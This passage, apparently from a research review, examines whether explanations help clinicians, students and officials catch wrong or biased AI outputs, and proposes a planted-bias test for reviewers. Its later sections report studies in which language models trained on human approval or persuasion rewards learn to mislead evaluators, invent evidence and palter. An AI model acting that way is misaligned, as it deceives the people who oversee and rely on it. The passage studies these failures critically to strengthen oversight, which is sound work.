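With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have done nothing or undone as much as two thirds of the damage, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

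If heat maps helped clinicians recognise a bad model, they should have narrowed the gap between clinicians' accuracy with the standard model and with the biased one. Accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the standard model when clinicians saw no heat maps, and 13.5 points higher when they did. The heat maps seem to have raised accuracy slightly with both models without helping clinicians tell them apart. The warnings in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues didn't help people tell good models from bad ones either.

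A clinician who ignored the biased model would have stayed at about 73% accuracy, so it must have changed many clinicians' minds. To benefit from the heat map, they had to know that the colours show what influenced the model, see that the ribs are little help in diagnosing pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and go back to their own diagnosis. Accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. Jabbour, the trial's first author, told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

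The heat map was also less explicit than a written rule. It showed which parts of the image the model used, but not that the model was estimating age. The heat map was enough to cast doubt on a single diagnosis of pneumonia, but an official deciding whether the hospital should use the model at all would also need to know about the age estimate, which is the most important fact for that decision.

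Doctors can miss an AI system's mistake even when the evidence of it is easier to read than a heat map. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then treated patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and didn't work at all in another. In both, the physicians gave it more often to the patients classified as sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Most never used the patients' recoveries to correct the system's mistake.

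### Doctors who resisted wrong advice

Some experts seem to resist misleading explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on photographs of skin conditions. Participants got an AI model's prediction either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

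The public had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if they also saw a written explanation. The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition, and wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever type of explanation they saw. A version of the study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about it from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall. An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a novice may treat it as evidence.

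However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases when they worked unaided. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another becomes no less accurate, so measuring accuracy can't detect that kind of deference. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues started at 73%, and their accuracy fell sharply. The two results may therefore differ because the groups started at different levels of accuracy, not because one was better at spotting errors.

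Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so both groups faced equally difficult cases. They counted participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI model did. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But a participant who ignored the AI model and knew too little to get the difficult cases right would also count as deferential. The comparison is some evidence that experience protects people, but it is weaker than the word "firewall" implies.

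The protection also depended on when the physicians saw the prediction. Among those who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI model's answer before giving their own. Doctors who see the explanation first have no diagnosis of their own to check it against, and may interpret the image to fit it.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report by Zewe on the same research, states that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made the physicians worse.

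#### Radiologists and three kinds of answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 difficult cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

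| Format of the answer | Gain in accuracy over no help | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30.4% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, the last column counts only the diagnosis that GPT-4 put first.

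Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors, and it may help more than a list of diagnoses does. But radiologists who got a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation rejected wrong answers about as often as those who got the reasoning. The reasoning group also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

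The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, in five when it gave a single diagnosis, and in seven when it gave a list, judged by the top entry, so the groups weren't always judging the same mistakes. Still, a rise from about 30% to at least 63% is large. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

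#### Explanations that helped

Explanations have helped experts in other studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI model's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

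The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they were given an AI model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

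Average accuracy can rise modestly even when the failure that Jabbour and colleagues found is present. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes doctors follow the model more often will raise their average accuracy, even if it makes them worse at catching the model's errors. To find out whether reviewers can catch errors, researchers have to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

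### True explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can mislead a doctor even if all its claims about the patient are correct. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI model's suggested findings on chest X-rays. The participants had training in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 images in four sets: one with no explanations, one with heat maps, one with written explanations and one with both. The model's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

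Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. These ratings do not measure whether the explanation is faithful, because a true statement about an X-ray may have played no part in how the model reached its answer. They also do not measure whether the diagnosis is right. For example, an explanation may correctly describe a cloudy patch, but the patch may come from pneumonia when the model's suggested diagnosis is bleeding.

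Doctors did worse when a wrong diagnosis came with a mostly correct explanation, or a correct diagnosis with a mostly wrong one. In these cases, their accuracy with heat maps was 4.9% lower than with no explanation. Written explanations influenced them more. When the diagnosis was wrong and the written explanation mostly correct, doctors were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI model than if they had seen no explanation. They failed to use the evidence against the diagnosis that the X-ray still contained. When the explanation and diagnosis matched in quality, heat maps and text together worked better than either alone.

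The participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format helped them. They liked written explanations best. The same image classifier had produced the suggestions in all four sets, but participants thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

A reasonable recommendation with a nonsensical explanation can also do harm. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the feature scores between features, and experts checked that the resulting explanations made no medical sense. The recommended doses stayed the same, and nobody told the clinicians about the shuffling. Proper explanations had helped, but the shuffled ones reduced the benefit and sometimes reversed it, mainly among junior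 doctors.

Only eight clinicians took part, with ten cases, so the comparison between junior and senior doctors had four people in each group. The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so a doctor who noticed the nonsense and sensibly became less confident would have scored worse.

### Practising clinicians and law students

The bail experiment tested only students, but in the clinical trials a biased model also led hundreds of working clinicians to worse decisions about the kind of patients they treat. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had about ten times as many participants as the bail experiment and compared their answers with correct diagnoses. It also included an unbiased model, which the bail experiment lacked.

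The clinicians failed differently from the students, who used the information about race and gender when they had it. The clinicians had information that revealed the fault but mostly didn't benefit from it. This may be because the fault was plainer in the explanations the students saw. The words "African American" in a rule need no interpretation, but a clinician has to work out what colour on the ribs in an X-ray means.

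None of these trials gave professionals an explanation designed to hide a planted bias. Li and Yin removed the model's reasons completely, but their participants were online workers. No one has yet directly tested how practising experts respond when the information that would reveal the bias is missing, although expertise can't supply information that is in neither the explanation nor the case.

Doctors who resisted wrong advice could compare it with a scan or photograph and with their own diagnosis. An official who approves a bail model based on a list of rules has no such check, so the doctors' resistance gives little reason to expect that more experienced officials would have rejected the model.

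## Written explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose. Most experiments on these explanations measure whether people trust wrong answers, not whether they approve biased models. The results therefore apply most directly to case-by-case review of individual answers, and only by analogy to sign-off review of a model.

A reviewer can check a surrogate by counting how often its outputs match the model's, but a written explanation has no outputs to compare. It gives reasons why an answer is right, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

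In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model, DeepSeek R1, answer difficult exam questions. They then told another model, DeepSeek V3, to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. V3 got only the question and the answer, so its explanations could not report how R1 had reached its answers. Yet participants said in 83% of cases that these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For R1's own reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it generates before answering, the figure was 56.5%.

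A trace may not be faithful either. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces didn't reflect what produced the answer. But an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because a sound argument for an answer is a reason to believe it, whoever wrote the argument. So whether written explanations help or mislead depends on whether readers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

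### False verdicts with and without reasons

A wrong answer can persuade people even without an explanation. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a false explanation adds to that effect. Its 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The label was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old.

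| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Both together | +1.03 | −2.44 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. The explanations made the wrong verdicts more convincing, but the verdicts alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect. Without a verdict-only group, the explanations would have appeared to cause all of it.

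Wrong verdicts alone also changed people's ratings of trivia, but adding reasons had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need a reason to change their minds. The trivia materials also contain at least one mistake. The experimenters counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

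The paper's title claims that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. The evidence is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This measure favours deceptive explanations if people start out mostly right. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one.

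#### Bad logic

Some of the deceptive reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. One false headline said Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI system said this was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour, which is a different event. Reasons with invalid logic lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones (p = 0.02). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the negative coefficient and the section's heading both indicate a decrease. The effect was not significant for true headlines.

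Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them from deceptive explanations. Such teaching would help only against arguments whose conclusions don't follow from their premises. Another false headline said that Elon Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook, and the deceptive reason given was that he had offered to buy Facebook. The experimenters classed this explanation as logically valid, so a reader can reject it only by knowing or checking that the premise is false.

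Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when they saw deceptive explanations. But they gave that rating after judging the headline, so an explanation that sounded informative may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

### Trust that depends on the explanation

Newer models write more polished explanations. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to write explanations for answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Each of the 205 participants saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and chose the main basis for each rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

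People relied on the explanation for about 65% of their trust ratings. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on persuasive explanations can't detect wrong answers.

The 0.06-point difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.253). This doesn't prove that trust was equal, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.16, so a large difference is unlikely. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this interval suggests, because the analysis treats all of a person's ratings as independent.

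A more serious problem is that people chose the basis for their trust after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably credit their own knowledge, so the rating wouldn't count as explanation-based. The explanation-based ratings would then come mostly from questions on which people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The small difference is therefore partly due to how the ratings were sorted. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

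The experiment also can't show how much trust the explanations created, because no group saw a wrong answer without a persuasive explanation. People might have trusted a bare answer almost as much, since most of the effect in Danry and colleagues' study came from the verdict alone.

Trust also depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
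|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Despite the explanation, people could often tell when an answer to an easy question was wrong. But they trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions and in medicine and business. The paper is inconsistent about whether the explanations of right answers also used persuasive techniques. If those explanations didn't, the wrong answers simply had more persuasive explanations in those subjects.

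The explanations that won the most trust generally read like sober expert writing suited to the subject. Flattery and emotional appeals usually worked less well. A reviewer who watches for salesmanship may therefore miss the explanations most likely to mislead.

Participants in this study rated their trust but didn't have to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. They also saw three wrong answers for every right one, far more errors than most people would tolerate from a real system. Their average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, so some of them may have noticed how often the answers were wrong.

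### What counts as false trust

Palod and colleagues did ask people to accept or reject answers. Their participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the questions, which came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Palod and colleagues recruited five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

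- R1's reasoning trace
- a short summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against the answer

They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, differs from the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a group accepts 60 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. Its false trust is 50/110, or 45%. If an explanation leads the group to accept 75 right answers and the same 50 wrong ones, false trust falls to 50/125, or 40%, even though the group still accepts half of the wrong answers.

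False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates of 75% and 50%, only 50 of the 725 accepted answers would be wrong, or 7%. A low figure may therefore reflect an accurate model rather than careful readers. Measuring how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately is a better way to judge an explanation.

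These shares follow from two figures that Palod and colleagues report. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because each person saw as many wrong answers as right ones,

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For reasoning traces, this gives 76.0% × 42.1/57.9 ≈ 55%. The full results are:

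| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

#### Did the traces only persuade?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They also write that both increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in their own results false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

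The figures don't support the first claim for traces either. With a trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than with the answer alone, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper puts the share of wrong answers accepted at 54.2% with the answer alone and 54.0% with a trace, which would mean no increase. People who saw traces also judged as many answers correctly as those who saw two-sided explanations, which Palod and colleagues describe as the only format that genuinely helped.

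The data are compatible with traces that help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and with traces that only make people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The percentages imply about 95 judgments of right answers and 95 of wrong ones in each group. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2 to 28 points for the rise in right answers accepted, and from −12 to 16 points for the rise in wrong ones. The difference between the two rises could easily be due to chance. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made several judgments.

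The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, though they raised acceptance of right answers more, by 14 points.

People judged answers less accurately when they thought the explanation had helped. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found a trace helpful, but accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly when they found it unhelpful. They seem to have treated an understandable trace as a sign that the answer was right, though such answers were often wrong.

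#### Arguments for and against

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 53% for those who saw the answer alone and 58% for those who saw a one-sided explanation. The two-sided group also accepted more right answers than the answer-only group did. However, neither reduction in wrong answers accepted would be statistically significant, even if the judgments were independent.

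The arguments against an answer did not always identify a real error. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without finding one in the solution. Such warnings may encourage readers to recheck an answer, but they can also make them doubt a correct one. When participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. There were few such judgments, so the drop may be due to chance.

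A two-sided explanation also depends on the quality of its case against the answer. A company that leaves race out of its explanation of a bail model is unlikely to list race among the arguments against the model. A language model that writes both sides without knowing that the bail model uses race can't supply the missing argument either. Two-sided explanations may help with mistakes that a critic can find in the question or the answer, but a planted bias may not be detectable from either.

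### When explanations helped people find errors

The value of a written explanation seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools.

In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered a puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. They could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either prose from a language model or a heat map.

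| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, without improving their accuracy.

A second puzzle experiment compared separate groups of 20 students on ten puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. On those four, students who saw a written explanation rejected the AI's answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave each option. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so they are weak evidence that written explanations hide errors. No type of help improved overall accuracy significantly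 beyond what students achieved with the AI's answer alone.

On the LSAT questions, written explanations clearly helped. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
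| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI on its own. The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. It is less clear whether the gain in corrected errors was significant, because the paper gives the same test result for both measures, probably by mistake. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

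Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits a verbal task better than a visual one. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so readers may be able to spot a faulty explanation. That would be harder with a visual puzzle, where they have to translate the words back into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models and questions for the two tasks, so they can't establish the cause.

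Outside evidence may help in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people who saw explanations didn't over-rely on the AI any more than people who saw none. Participants could also consult evidence, and their comments suggest they often used it to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more.

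### Persuasion without a deceiver

Li and Yin deliberately tuned feature scores to change people's decisions, but written explanations might become misleading unintentionally because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to an unconvincing right one, this training may reward persuasiveness as well as accuracy.

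*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The reward for the reading task came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on their general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

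Human evaluators then judged the outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the outputs' correctness. Evaluators also accepted many more wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
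|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators tried at least as hard with these outputs. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

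Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that what the training rewarded, rather than the training process itself, caused the other models to mislead people.

#### An objection to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the study's code. The reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The language model was given only the beginning of the story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to give correct answers.

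Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%. At least part of the improvement came from giving both models the full story, because the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance when the stories were cut short again. But its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the choice of model may also have mattered.

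The critics repeated only one of the original experiment's three set-ups and none of its tests on people. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain a model to see whether this changed the result. They accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but object that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

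The objection doesn't affect the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs after the training, but it undermines the claim that standard training produces models with this effect. The flawed set-up may still be useful for studying what happens when approval is based on an explanation alone. A reward model that reads an argument without the story is in much the same position as an official who reads a bail model's rules without seeing the model.

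#### Later studies

More recent experiments also link rewards for satisfaction or persuasion to misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. Paltering resembles the padding in the bar exam study, where accurate charts led people to trust a discriminatory model.

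In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to convince a juror, played by another language model, that a defendant was guilty. They gave the model the evidence from a historical criminal trial at London's Old Bailey and rewarded it almost entirely for how much the juror's belief changed. When the juror was hard to convince, the number of claims the model invented rose from about one per trial to more than six.

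Wei and colleagues then asked the trained models whether the invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising them as false, even when they weren't playing the prosecutor. Some of the invented claims therefore look more like errors than lies. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to change the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention. The best results came from combining a penalty for misleading tactics with instructions and examples of honest persuasion. The juror was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the invented claims would have convinced a person.

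An ordinary explanation may mislead as much as one designed to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judged whether answers were correct. Plain explanations of wrong answers lowered the models' rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones by 12.5. Two models, however, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. These judges were not people either, but the one-sided explanations in the study by Palod and colleagues came from a similarly plain instruction to explain why an answer was correct.

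A misleading explanation can therefore arise without anyone intending to deceive, and perhaps even without training. A company could draft several descriptions of its bail model and keep the one reviewers liked best, which is the kind of drift Herman warned about.

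## How to test and strengthen a review

An organisation can test whether its reviewers would catch a biased model by giving them one to review. The UK's data protection regulator suggests something similar in ICO's *Human review*, a guidance page that lists "mystery shopping exercises" using deliberately misleading information as one way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

Checklists are cheaper than experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives example items, such as whether reviewers have had training and whether someone has told them that people tend to over-trust AI. But an office could tick every box and still approve a model that uses race. An experiment measures whether people catch bad outputs, but it needs staff who know how to run user studies.

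Questions of fairness also often have no agreed right answer to score people against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony may be the only workable way to prove that someone relied too much on a system. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a bias in the model, because they know what they put there.

### A test in five steps

1. Build a biased model and a clean model with about the same accuracy.
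2. Prepare a faithful and a misleading explanation of the biased model, and a faithful explanation of the clean one.
3. Assign real reviewers at random to one of these three explanations, without telling them that the test is about bias.
4. Record whether each reviewer approves the model, their reasons and their confidence.
5. Compare how often they reject the biased model with how often they reject the clean one.

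The two models need similar accuracy because reviewers may otherwise reject the biased one for its visible mistakes. This happened in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Three of the four faulty classifiers gave wrong breeds, for example because the researchers had scrambled the training labels. People rejected these mainly for the wrong breeds and made little use of the highlighted images. They were much less sure about the fourth classifier, which relied on the photo's background.

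Testers should also confirm that the model learned the bias. Adebayo and colleagues added an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, to images that the model had not assigned to the class associated with that signal, then counted how often its output switched to that class. They considered a model faulty if more than 85% of outputs switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal tested. For a bail model, testers can change only the race in each record and count how many outputs change. They should also run this check on the clean model, whose outputs should rarely change, and compare its outputs by race to see whether it might be using a proxy for race.

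The faithful explanation needs checking too. When Adebayo and colleagues compared highlighted X-rays of hands with the region that the faulty model used, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for a text tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for a blurred background, where 1 means identical. Some methods also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. If testers gave reviewers highlights that didn't show the blur, they would wrongly blame the reviewers for missing it. The bail experiment avoided this problem because its biased model was a readable set of rules.

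Along with the explanation, reviewers should get everything they would have in a normal review, including documents, accuracy figures and the chance to question the developer, because the test is useful for showing whether these make up for what the explanation leaves out. With only an explanation that fits both models equally well, reviewers could not tell the models apart, and the test would reveal nothing new.

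Showing some reviewers a faithful explanation of a biased model and others a misleading one helps identify why a review fails. If reviewers reject the model after a faithful explanation but approve it after a misleading one, the review is missing information. The law students followed this pattern, with 10 of 11 rejecting the model when they saw its rules and only 1 of 9 rejecting it after seeing the misleading surrogate. If reviewers approve the model even with a faithful explanation, they are failing to use information they have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether overseers can access the relevant cues and whether they can detect them.

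A reviewer's reasons matter because a yes or no can hide what they noticed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, most people who judged the background-reliant classifier reported that the highlights weren't on the part of the image they expected, but they didn't firmly reject the model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. Testers should therefore ask what the reviewer thinks the model uses, but only after the reviewer has decided, because the question could prompt suspicion.

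Recording reviewers' confidence shows whether a change to the review makes them more accurate or only more certain. If the reviewers approve the planted model, someone outside the review must be able to stop it from going into use.

### Scoring the verdicts

A reviewer who rejects every model will catch all the biased ones, so the share of biased models that reviewers reject doesn't measure their skill. Signal detection theory separates skill from strictness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

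The theory assumes that each model leaves a reviewer with some level of suspicion. For clean models these levels form a bell curve, and for biased models they form the same curve shifted upwards. The size of that shift, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity $d'$. Reviewers reject a model when their suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion $c$. Let $H$ be the share of biased models rejected and $F$ the share of clean ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

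$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\big].$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If a team of reviewers rejects 90% of biased models and 20% of clean ones, then $d'$ = 1.28 − (−0.84) ≈ 2.1. The table compares this team with three other hypothetical teams.

| Team | Biased models rejected | Clean models rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
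|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| D | 12% | 12% | 0 | +1.17 |

Team C catches as many biased models as team A, but it can't tell them from clean ones. Teams A and B are equally skilled, and if half the models are biased, both are right 85% of the time, but B approves twice as many biased models as A. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can conceal such a difference, and that the design of an AI tool can shift people's thresholds without anyone noticing. In its experiments, expertise didn't prevent these shifts.

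These figures also show how likely an approved model is to be biased. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models submitted are biased. Team A approves 2 of those and 64 of the 80 clean ones, so about 3% of the models it approves are biased. Team C approves 2 biased models and 8 clean ones, so 20% of the models it approves are biased. That is the same share as among all the models submitted, so team C's approval gives no information about whether a model is biased.

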